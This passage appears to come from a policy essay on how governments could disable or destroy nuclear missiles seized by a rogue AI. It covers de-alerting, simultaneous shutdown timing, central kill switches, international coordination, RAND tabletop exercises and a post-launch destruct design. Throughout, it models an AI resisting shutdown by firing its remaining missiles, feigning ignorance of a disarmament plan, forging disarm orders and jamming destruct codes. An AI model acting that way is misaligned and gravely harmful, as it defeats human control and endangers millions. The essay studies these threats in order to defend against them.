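Even ordinary maintenance shows how highly the military values availability. A missile that is out of service cannot cover its target, so planners may reassign the target to another missile, typically arranging this 45 days in advance. *The Author Responds* (von Hippel 2024) argues that this priority is the main obstacle to change. Every US missile warhead has an assigned target, and in von Hippel's view Strategic Command cares more about covering every target, however minor, than about avoiding a mistaken launch.

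Borja cannot recommend particular repairs without access to secret information, but concludes that safety measures are desirable even if they reduce availability. Software reviewers have to find a weakness before they can fix it, whereas an open circuit in the silo stops a launch command whichever weakness an intruder used to send it.

### Disabling another state's missiles

The AI might take over missiles that belong to another country, whose government could not or would not disable them. Outsiders might then consider a left-of-launch attack, which disables another state's missiles or their command system before the missiles can fire. The name comes from a timeline where events before the launch are to its left.

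The Pentagon became interested in such attacks as a form of missile defence. In April 2016 Brian McKeon, a senior defence official, told Congress that disabling missiles before launch would reduce the burden on interceptors, which are expensive and will always be too few to stop every missile. The methods under discussion included cyberattacks, which the United States has reportedly used to try to sabotage North Korea's missile programme.

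Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, argues that disabling missiles with cyberattacks would create many of the problems it is meant to solve. An interceptor is used only after someone has fired a missile, but a cyberattack would probably have to come before launch, and the attacker would need to have broken into the other side's networks well before that. The cyberattack would therefore be difficult to present as purely defensive.

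Other countries also could not tell how large the threat was. Russia and China can see that there are too few American interceptors to stop a large attack, but they have no way to count cyberweapons. Even if American officials intended to use these only against North Korea, they could not prove it. Futter expects Russia to respond by keeping its missiles on high alert, and China by building more missiles and perhaps reconsidering its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

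The danger would be greatest in a crisis, when a government that suspected someone had tampered with its missiles might decide to launch them while they still worked. China is rumoured to run its nuclear and conventional forces through some of the same command systems, so it might mistake an attack on its conventional forces for an attempt to disable its nuclear weapons.

Some of these objections would be weaker if the AI had clearly taken control and the missiles' owner asked for help, because the attack would then be neither a surprise nor a threat. But the helper would need to have broken in already, perhaps years before, and would have to admit it. The break-in would also have left an opening in a nuclear command system, which the AI could find. Futter distinguishes between attacks that disable weapons and attacks that cause a launch, but the same access might allow both. In the 1990s,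 investigators led by the Pentagon found an unprotected electronic back door into the radio network that carries launch orders to American submarines. The Navy worried that crews might receive and obey a false order, and overhauled the whole system.

Outsiders would also find it hard to know whether their attack had worked. If 50 foreign missiles stopped communicating, the attackers would be in the same position as the crews in Wyoming, but without cameras at the silos or teams who could drive there. If the country had a fail-deadly system like Perimeter, the loss of contact could itself help trigger a launch.

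Futter would prefer that nuclear-armed states agree not to carry out cyberattacks on one another's weapons or command systems, but concedes that such an agreement would be hard to verify. It would also remove some of the ways an AI might get into those systems, because states would have less reason to plant hidden access.

### The dispute over de-alerting

Permanently safing every missile would be a form of de-alerting, because preparing a launch would then take hours instead of minutes. Supporters and opponents of de-alerting have argued since the 1990s, mostly without considering AI, about which kind of nuclear war is more likely to start by mistake.

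Supporters of disabling missiles began their case with Russia. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's nuclear forces ran short of money, and local power companies cut off electricity to some nuclear weapons sites over unpaid bills. Blair (1997) reported that the equipment controlling Russian nuclear weapons often malfunctioned and that critical electronics sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. A missile with an open safety switch or no warhead would be harmless even if its electronics switched to combat mode.

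The other argument is that warning systems can raise false alarms. On June 3, 1980, a failed computer chip made screens at Strategic Air Command show incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber pilots received orders to start their engines, and crews prepared ICBMs for launch, before officers noticed that the number of missiles was fluctuating randomly. In January 1995, a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights set off Russia's warning system, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a launch. Borja adds that one American satellite system detects about 8,000 infrared events a year, of which only about 200 are missile launches. Ground crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report each event to higher command.

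Von Hippel worries most that a president will authorise a launch by mistake. If every missile were safed, the president could not order ICBMs to fire in the few minutes before the supposed attack arrived, so there would be time to find out whether the attack was real, even if an AI had faked the warning.

Opponents answer, as the Obama administration did in 2010, that an adversary might attack before the missiles were ready again. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned in 1998 that a crisis could start a race to re-alert. If two countries had both de-alerted, each might feel it had to make its missiles ready on a fixed schedule. If one could restore its force in nine hours and the other needed four days, the slower country would be exposed for more than three days, and would have a reason to start restoring its force at the first sign of trouble. De-alerting could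 therefore increase the pressure on a president.

How serious this is depends on what other nuclear forces a country has. The United States keeps about 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea, by von Hippel's count, and these would survive an attack on its silos. Russia's forces were more exposed. Blair argued in 2008 that they were vulnerable to a surprise attack, and that the United States should therefore stand down first so that Russia would feel safe enough to follow. Ideally, both would stand down together.

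Submarines make it safe to take the silos off alert because their own missiles remain ready to fire, but an AI that could deceive submarine crews would still have those missiles to use. Safing only the ICBMs would greatly reduce the number of missiles an intruder could launch within minutes, without removing the threat.

An AI might also start the race to re-alert missiles by persuading one government that its rival had begun making missiles ready. Real re-alerting would send hundreds of maintenance workers driving between silos, where satellites could see them. Their absence from satellite images would help a government disprove a false report, unless the AI had also altered the images. Even so, a government deceived about re-alerting would have hours to discover the deception, rather than the minutes it would have if deceived about an incoming attack.

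As candidates, George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised keeping nuclear weapons on high alert, but neither ended the practice as president. In 2010, 144 countries backed a UN resolution calling on the United States and Russia to reduce the readiness of their forces. The United States voted against it and Russia abstained. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reported that China's military had begun to argue for putting nuclear weapons on alert and building a warning system, and noted that new warning systems tend to produce more false alarms. After decades of trying to change Pentagon policy, von Hippel now thinks the United States should get rid of its ICBMs, and sees an opportunity in the delays and rising costs of their replacement.

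Brown and Lewis propose a compromise that doesn't change the hardware. The president would drop the requirement for a prompt response and tell the military to plan and practise for retaliation over several days. Some forces would stay on alert, mainly to give the president time to confirm what had happened. This avoids a race to put missiles back on alert, because no one would have to visit a silo before the missiles could be launched.

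A policy of waiting days before ordering a launch would help considerably against an AI that worked by deception, since the president would be much harder to rush, but it would do almost nothing against an AI with stolen codes, because the missiles would still respond to a valid order within minutes.

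## Disabling every missile at once

An AI that noticed people disabling its missiles could fire the ones that still worked. Even if it had only been holding them as a threat, losing some would give it a reason to use the rest quickly, so a half-finished shutdown could be worse than no attempt at all. Nuclear strategists call the pressure to fire weapons before losing them "use or lose", usually when discussing governments. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the Soviet Union meant its Perimeter system to relieve this pressure, so that leaders would not feel they had to launch on an ambiguous warning.

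### The timing condition

To avoid that outcome, people must disable the last missile before the AI can detect the first loss and complete a launch. If S is the time between disabling the first missile and the last, D is the time the AI takes to notice, and L is the time it needs to launch, the condition is:

S < D + L

L is short. Minuteman missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive an order. In Russia, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, automation cut the time needed to retarget and launch every missile to 10 seconds once the leadership had decided to fire. D could be close to zero if the AI can read the same status reports as the launch crews. Every missile would then have to be disabled within two minutes in the United States and 10 seconds in Russia. Safing the Minuteman IIs in 1991 took two days, which is more than 1,000 times longer than the American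 limit.

The condition, though, limits the time between disabling the first missile and the last, not the length of the whole operation. Commanders could send a team to every silo, wait until all the entrances were open, and have the teams open the safety switches at an agreed moment. With four people per silo, 400 silos would take 1,600 people, compared with 360 in Blair's calculation, where each team visited five silos in turn.

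The weakness of this plan is that the AI might notice the preparations. Workers telephone the launch centre before they enter a silo, and 400 maintenance visits on the same morning would look very odd. The AI could launch at the first sign of an attempt, which may come hours before the first missile is disabled.

Destroying the missiles from outside would also be too slow. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, considers whether a country with a large lead in AI could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Weapons fired from submarines near the coast, or from orbit, could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the rival's leaders would need 15 or more to assess the attack and order a response. The attackers would have that margin only because people need time to deliberate. An AI that already held the launch codes could order a launch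 as soon as satellites detected the attack, and Minuteman missiles could be in the air about three minutes after the attackers fired.

### Secrecy instead of speed

People could also meet the condition by making D very long, so that the AI does not notice the work. The 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* depicts such a plan. The United States gives a supercomputer, Colossus, full control of its missiles, and Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart. The two governments then agree on a three-year programme to replace the missiles' detonation triggers with fakes that the computers cannot detect. When Colossus orders them to aim their missiles at other countries, technicians use the retargeting as cover to replace the triggers faster. The plan seems to be working until Colossus announces that it has been watching them and detonates two of the missiles, killing thousands of people.

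As a thought experiment, the film shows that people cannot measure D by waiting. The conspirators took the computer's silence to mean it had not noticed. But an AI that had noticed would have no reason to react while it still had plenty of working missiles, and it would benefit from letting people think their plan was safe.

A real government would have further problems. Replacing parts in hundreds of missiles requires work orders, deliveries and travel, which all leave computer records. The government's deterrent would also be partly fake, and it would have to hide this from its rivals as well as from the AI.

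### The odds of leaving no missile

Even with perfect timing, some missiles will survive if some of the disabling devices or teams fail. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, about as many ICBMs as the United States has, and people disable each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*⁴⁰⁰, and the average number of survivors is 400 × (1 − *p*).

| Chance of disabling each missile | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
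|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 99.99% | 96% | 0.04 |

These numbers, and the others in this section's worked examples, illustrate how demanding the task is. They are not estimates of how well any real method would work. A method that works 99 times in 100 would almost always leave the AI with at least one missile. To have an even chance of disabling every missile, a method could fail no more than about once in 580 attempts. To have a 99% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 40,000.

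Using two methods on each missile would help greatly. If each method works 99% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail on only about one missile in 10,000, which gives the 96% in the last row. But independence is hard to arrange. If the same teams carried out both methods on the same orders, a forged message cancelling the operation would stop both.

Even one surviving missile is serious, but the number matters too. A government considering a first strike would have to ask whether it could tolerate the loss of what pimpale calls "a city or two", and people trying to stop an AI would face the same question. They would also have to worry about where the surviving missiles were aimed, because a country hit by one might retaliate with weapons that nobody had disabled.

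An imperfect attempt can still be better than waiting. Let *r* be the chance that the AI will fire all 400 missiles if people leave it alone, and assume that if they try to disarm it, it will fire any missiles that still work. On average, the AI then fires 400 × *r* missiles if people wait and 400 × (1 − *p*) if they try. If *p* is 99%, trying is better whenever *r* is above 1%. But if the AI notices when people have disabled only half the missiles and fires the other 200, trying is better only when *r* is above 50%.

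This comparison counts missiles, not deaths, so it makes an attempt that leaves a few missiles working look more successful than it is. Four missiles aimed at the largest cities would do far more than 1% of the damage of 400, because many of the 400 would be aimed at other missiles or military bases.

### A fault that affects every missile

Real failures are rarely independent. The disabling devices might share a design, a supplier or a piece of software that the AI had altered. Add a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that leaves all 400 missiles able to launch, and the results become:

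- chance that none survives: 0.99 × *p*⁴⁰⁰
- average number of survivors: 4 + 0.99 × 400 × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 99.99%, the chance that no missile survives falls only from 96% to 95%. But the average number of survivors rises from 0.04 to about 4, because one attempt in a hundred leaves the entire force intact. More reliable devices would barely lower this average, which would still be 4 if every device were perfect apart from the shared fault.

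Dividing the force into groups with nothing in common would limit how many missiles a single shared fault could leave working. If the 400 missiles were in eight squadrons of 50, and each squadron had an independent 1% chance of a shared fault, the chance of disabling every missile would fall to 89%. But a shared fault would then usually leave 50 missiles working instead of 400. The loose circuit card in Wyoming was a fault of about this size, since it affected only one squadron.

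A common cause of failure can also make it more likely that every missile is disabled. If each missile independently has a 1% chance of staying usable, the chance of disabling them all is 1.8%. If the 1% comes entirely from a single shared cause, which leaves either every missile usable or none, the chance of disabling them all is 99%. The average number of usable missiles left is 4 in both cases. The statistical argument for a single switch is that it replaces an almost certain small failure with a rare total one.

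### The central-switch dilemma

A central switch would send one signal to a receiver in every silo. Radio waves would reach all of them in a fraction of a second, far faster than travelling teams could, so S would be close to zero and the AI would have no time to respond.

The switch would also be the most valuable target in the country's nuclear forces, for an enemy planning an attack and for the AI. The AI might block the signal, or alter the receivers so that they reported the missiles as disabled when they weren't. It could also threaten to use the switch and leave the country defenceless against a rival unless the government gave in to its demands.

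These risks last as long as the switch exists, even if the emergency it was built for never comes. If the chance of accidental or hostile use were 0.1% a year, the chance over 30 years would be about 3%. Whether the switch is worth having depends on how likely an AI takeover is in the same period and how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

That harm depends partly on how quickly crews could reverse the shutdown. If they could restore the missiles in a few minutes from their launch centres, a false signal would do little damage, and an enemy would gain little from sending one. But an AI in control of the launch centres could restore the missiles too. If crews had to visit each silo to restore the missiles, the AI could not undo the shutdown, but an enemy would have hours to attack.

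Some features would make the switch harder to misuse, but they would not remove the dilemma. It could have its own receivers and cables, with no connection to the rest of NC3. The signal could be designed to disable missiles but not re-enable them. Splitting the code among several officials would keep any one of them from using it alone, although finding enough of them might take longer than the AI needed to launch.

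The switch would also be hard to test, because a full test would temporarily disarm the country. The military would probably test it on a few missiles at a time. Those tests would find faulty receivers but might never reveal a fault in the central transmitter that appeared only when it signaled every silo at once.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how similar devices could instead make American promises not to attack first more believable. One, called an active shield, would build limits into weapons developed with AI so that nobody could physically use them for a first strike. Another, automatic degradation, would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected a first strike.

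An active shield would have no timing problem, because the limit would always be in place. But a weapon that may be used only in retaliation needs a way to detect an attack, and an AI could falsify that information. Automatic degradation would start only after the first strike had begun, so at best it would stop later launches. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls it very unlikely today that the United States would give up its sovereignty in such a fundamental way. A government would object to sharing an off switch for its missiles with other countries for the same reason.

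### Why states might not act together

If an AI controlled one country's missiles, that country could disable them without anyone else's help. The problem becomes international if the AI may have reached several arsenals, or if nobody knows which arsenals it has reached. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 99% chance of disabling its whole force, independently of the others, the chance that all nine succeeded would be 91%, and it would fall to 39% if each state's chance were 90%.

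Those figures assume that every state tries. A government might refuse because it feared being the only one to disarm. The table uses game theory to show how much this fear matters when two states each choose whether to disable their missiles. Each cell gives the outcome's value to state A, then its value to state B. These numbers are also only illustrations.

| | B disables | B stays armed |
|---|---|---|
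| **A disables** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A stays armed** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best if both disable their missiles, because the AI then has nothing to fire. A state that disarms alone does worst, since it is exposed to its rival and to whatever the AI can launch from the rival's territory. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each state wants to disable its missiles if and only if the other does.

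Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B disabling its missiles. Disabling is worth 3*q* to A on average, and staying armed is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A should therefore disable its missiles if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If disarming while B stays armed would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 0, A would need to be at least 86% confident.

If being the only armed state were worth 4 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by staying armed whatever the other does. Even a state that was sure its rival would disarm would stay armed, because cheating would give it its best outcome.

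Fear of the AI could turn the second game back into the first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. Adding risks such as misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation. The same would be true of missiles, because a government that believed an AI might fire any missile left armed would see much less advantage in being the only one with a working arsenal. But both governments would have to believe this at about the same time.

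They would have good reasons for suspicion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may make it much easier to find an opponent's warheads, missiles and submarines, and that every nuclear power will have to assume a growing risk of losing its force to a preventive strike. pimpale says that a state able to incapacitate all the others' arsenals at once, without suffering unacceptable damage in return, would have a decisive strategic advantage. If a rival warned that a rogue AI had taken over everyone's missiles and that everyone should switch them off immediately, a government already worried about this could suspect that the warning was the first step of an attack.

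### Verification and timing

Rivals usually deal with such suspicion by disarming in stages. Each side disables part of its force, inspectors check the work, and both move on to the next part. If two countries with 400 missiles each did this in ten equal steps, neither would ever have over 40 fewer working missiles than the other.

Disarming in stages would be a serious mistake against an AI, which could detect the first step and fire the remaining 360 missiles on each side. Disabling every missile at once requires speed and, ideally, secrecy, which conflicts with the time and openness that governments need to build trust.

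The only obvious way around this is to do the slow work before an emergency. Governments could inspect one another's disabling devices, station observers near the silos, agree on a signal and practise using it. In an emergency, they would all disable their missiles at once and check afterwards. Satellites could not confirm the result, because the safety switches are inside closed silos. The observers would have to look at the switches and report over a channel that the AI could not alter.

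Countries would be reluctant to allow even this much, because inspecting a disabling device would teach a rival how to disable the missile, perhaps without permission. An accurate report on every known silo would also miss any weapons a government had hidden. A country that hid 1% of a 400-missile force would have four missiles, as many as the 99% method would leave working by accident.

### Submarines at sea

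Silos are fixed, and pimpale writes that in peacetime most of a country's nuclear weapons are at known locations, including submarine ports, bomber airfields and the garrisons where mobile launchers are parked. The exceptions are a handful of submarines at sea. When a country raises its alert level, it sends more submarines to sea and disperses its mobile launchers. The best time to disable everything is therefore before anyone is alarmed, but governments would be least willing to do it then.

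Only a submarine's crew could disable its missiles at sea, and different submarines might receive the order hours apart. A submarine that missed the order could still launch all its missiles, so one lost message could have the same effect as a common-cause failure. A crew would also have good reason to doubt an order to disarm during a crisis, because an enemy preparing to attack would want to send the same order.

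Leaving the submarines armed might be better, since an AI would have to deceive several officers on each boat to launch its missiles. As with de-alerting, armed submarines would also make it less dangerous for a country to disable its other missiles if its rival did not. If they raised the value of that outcome in the table from 0 to 0.8, a government would need to be only about 17% confident that its rival would follow.

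This would do little for a country that keeps few or no submarines at sea, and it would mean giving up on disabling every missile.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Officials have rehearsed a related emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. All four used a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents took over robots, drones, autonomous vehicles and the control systems of water and power supplies. The scenario did not involve nuclear missiles.

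Each exercise lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The story was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics much as they were at the time. It had two parts:

1. A huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
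2. A week later, investigators confirm that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are seizing factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

Fifty people took part in all, and the mix varied a great deal from one run to the next.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top government officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
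| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the machines that the AI might control, but doubted that the United States could do it on a large scale. They asked which systems were riskiest, and whether a coordinated shutdown was "even possible". They did not know what systems the country had, and would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that made and operated them. Some participants thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a command. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario.

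Four short exercises cannot show whether a shutdown would work, since nobody tried one. But the same doubt came up in a group of current and former officials and in a group made up almost entirely of analysts, which suggests it did not come from one profession's way of thinking.

A missile force would be easier to shut down in some ways. The government owns the missiles, knows where every silo is and already has a safety switch in each Minuteman silo. But it would have far less time. The participants took a week to learn who had attacked them, while an AI with launch codes could fire within minutes.

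### Deciding whom to blame

The participants' view of China depended almost entirely on who they thought had launched the cyberattack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent China from making a move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because a country can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

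The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Disabling nuclear missiles would not belong on that list. It might be the right response to a rogue AI, but in a confrontation with China it would remove part of the country's deterrent. Preparing the missiles for use would be a mistake if an AI already controlled them. A government that lost contact with a squadron might have minutes to choose between the two, without knowing whether the cause was an enemy, an AI or a loose circuit card. The exercises suggest it might lean towards preparing the missiles, since participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push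 them towards more aggressive action.

The discussions of cooperation are limited because nobody played China. Participants in all four runs agreed that they would need other countries' help, but a Chinese leader might have suspected that the rogue AI was an American weapon. In one run, participants noted that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so even a willing partner might be hard to reach. Smith and colleagues list secure communications and a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, among the capabilities that participants wanted.

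RAND has continued to run exercises of this type. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Only France, of the three countries, has its own nuclear weapons, but preparing for a joint shutdown would require nuclear-armed rivals to practise with one another.

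### Hotlines

The United States and China have since begun to set up a channel like the one RAND's participants wanted. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, they said they would create a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that a related dialogue would cover methods of testing AI.

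As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Because the arrangements include no enforcement or verification, Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures rather than to arms control. Those measures were voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and accidents less likely to escalate.

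Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not commit either country to disabling anything if an AI acts without permission.

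Experts from the two countries have proposed more specific rules. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes papers from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI's action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang also wanted a ban on AI attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's NC3.

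A ban of this kind would also rule out stopping a rogue AI by sending another AI into a foreign command system to disable the missiles. The ban is probably still worthwhile, because the foreign country might be unable to tell the two AIs apart and could have only minutes to decide whether its rival was attacking. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

A hotline is useful only if someone answers it, and in February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen cite, explains that Chinese officials do not want to talk to the United States until their top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days. An AI could fire every land-based missile it controlled long before then.

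A channel between the United States and China would also connect only one of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan, for example, would need their own way to agree on a shutdown, or to explain why one of them had suddenly lost contact with its missiles.

Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on a short message and on what each side would do when it arrived, so that officers could act without waiting for their leaders to decide. But an AI might forge the message and trick one country into disarming alone.

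## Destroying missiles after launch

People who fail to disable a missile on the ground might still stop it after launch. Its owner could destroy or disarm it by radio if engineers had built in a post-launch destruct system, or the country under attack could try to shoot it down. Either method would allow far more time than the two minutes between a launch order and the launch.

Test missiles ordinarily carry destruct devices. A range safety officer watches each flight and can blow the missile up if it strays. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that an officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II submarine missile on its third test. Another officer destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle broke apart in 1986. Frankel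 pointed out that American missiles carrying nuclear warheads had no destruct devices, and they still don't.

The Air Force deliberately left self-destruct devices off its missiles. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, who warned that enemy agents who knew about any recall or self-destruct mechanism could use it to "dud" the weapons. It also quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all its missiles in midflight. A central switch for disabling missiles on the ground raises the same fear that an enemy could use it.

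### The 1971 agreement

Article 2 of the 1971 Accidents Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers accidents, unauthorised acts and any other "unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and lead to war. A launch by a rogue AI would clearly qualify. The country that owns the weapon must tell the other immediately and make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

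Frankel found it remarkable that the US government had signed this commitment and then deployed no means of carrying it out. He searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to destroy a nuclear missile after launch.

Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, wrote that the agreement created an obligation to make every "feasible" effort to prevent an accidental nuclear war. A government could therefore claim that no effort was feasible after launch. The article supports the case for a destruct system but does not clearly require one, and it covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

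### Frankel's design

Frankel called his device a destructive action link, by analogy with the permissive action link that locks a warhead. The system first detects that one of the country's own missiles has been launched. For an ICBM, Frankel suggested using radar near the missile field, sensors beside the silos or special circuits in the launch centre, with early-warning satellites as an independent check. Satellites or ships' radars could detect a submarine's missile. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, after a delay to keep the launch position secret.

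Someone then has to decide whether to destroy the missile. Frankel gave this decision to the people who can order a launch, since only they can say whether a launch was authorised. Below that level, no command post should control both launching and destroying. If leaders delegate the authority to launch missiles, they must also give the same level the authority to destroy them.

The control centre sends the missile a code. The Earth's curve blocks a direct radio path for most of the flight, so satellites relay the code. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which matches the Earth's rotation, would cover most flight paths.

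Frankel worked out the power for a broadcast of 50 different codes, enough for one Minuteman squadron. Each code is 32 bits long (a string of 32 ones and zeros), and the satellite repeats it six times, which makes 9,600 bits. He allowed ten minutes but left nine-tenths of that for silence between messages. The bits therefore have to fit into 60 seconds, at 160 a second. A signal this slow needs little power because the receiver can listen to a narrow band of frequencies and shut out most of the noise. The power is:

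P = 100 × *kTB* × 4π*R*² / (*GA*)

- *kTB* is the noise in the receiver, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. It depends on the receiver's temperature *T* and bandwidth *B*, and *k* is a physical constant.
- 100 is the margin by which the signal should exceed the noise, including an allowance for losses.
- *R* is the distance to the satellite, about 42,000 km.
- *G* is how strongly the satellite's 40-centimetre dish concentrates its beam, a factor of 158.
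- *A* is the effective area of the antenna on the warhead, about 8 square centimetres.

The answer is about 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses. Radio power is therefore no obstacle.

It is harder to destroy the warhead in a way that the other side will believe. Disarming it by radio would be the cheapest method, but the target country would still see a warhead coming and might fire back. Explosives on the rocket, like those used in test launches, would work during boost, before the target country's radars could see the missile. But deciding to destroy the missile could easily take longer than boost lasts, so Frankel also wanted a way to destroy the warhead in space.

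One option is a conventional charge on the re-entry vehicle, the shell around the warhead, big enough to wreck the vehicle and show up on the other side's radar. But a dishonest government could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact. Frankel's other option was to detonate the warhead itself at a very low yield near the top of its path. Satellites with X-ray detectors could confirm a nuclear explosion, which nobody could fake with a conventional charge.

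A nuclear explosion would be the best proof but also the hardest to accept. Explosions at high altitude ionise the thin air and disturb radar. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at 400 km would create an ionised region more than 400 km across. A tiny explosion much higher up should disturb radar far less, but stopping a squadron this way would take 50 of them, just when the threatened country most needed its radars. Designers would also have to give each warhead a remote command that causes a nuclear explosion, which is hard to reconcile with the "never" half of the always/never requirement.

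Cruise missiles are easier to stop after launch because a computer steers them throughout their flight. A signal could disarm the warhead, turn the missile towards an ocean or the North Pole, and make it climb so that others could see it. The signal could also make the missile crash.

In every case, the launching country would tell the threatened one the missile's position, time and trajectory, so it could see the destruction for itself. Frankel wanted hotline-style links built into the control centres to send this information. Each side gains if the other has a destruct system, so he suggested that the two countries launch the relay satellites together, with each country's secret circuits in a separate package.

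### The destruct code

General Power's objection depends on whether an enemy could learn the code. An enemy who tried to guess it would almost certainly fail. A 32-bit code has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion. If the missile accepts 100 tries, the chance that one of them is right is 100 ÷ 2³², or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 100 tries at each of 400 missiles, an enemy would have only about a 1 in 107,000 chance of destroying any of them.

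The limit on tries is a bigger problem with a rogue AI than with a foreign enemy, because the AI would want the missile it fired to arrive. It could broadcast 100 wrong codes to use up the tries before the real code came. Frankel would regularly change the frequency, the message layout and when the receiver listens, but an AI inside the system might know these details. Designers could instead drop the limit and rely on the receiver being slow. At 160 bits a second, it can take in only 3,000 codes in ten minutes, so a guesser would have about a 1 in 1.4 million chance per missile. A longer code would reduce that further.

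It is also impossible to break Frankel's code mathematically, because it is just a number picked at random, which no computer can calculate, however good its methods. The missile stores a copy and destroys itself if it receives the same number. Many modern ciphers instead depend on a problem that is easy to set and hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and an AI might break them by discovering a faster method. Frankel contrasted his code with encrypting the words "destroy the weapon". A codebreaker who intercepted that message could use it to attack the cipher and recognise words in later messages, but one random number gives no clue to the next.

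The missile field has to change the codes from time to time and tell the control centre the new ones. Frankel would protect these messages with a one-time pad, a second random number that both ends already hold. The sender compares the code and the pad bit by bit, and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. The receiver does the same with the message and the pad, which recovers the code. Frankel's example uses six bits:

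| | Bits |
|---|---|
| New destruct code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Pad, held at both ends | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Message sent over the line | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Message compared with the pad | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

An eavesdropper learns nothing from the message, because any possible code could have produced it with the right pad. This holds only if the pad is truly random and never reused, so someone has to keep delivering new pads.

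Someone could still steal the code, because it exists in the missile and in at least one control centre. Anyone who copied it from either place would not need to crack it. Frankel accepted that no design could eliminate the chance of espionage. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

### An AI inside the command system

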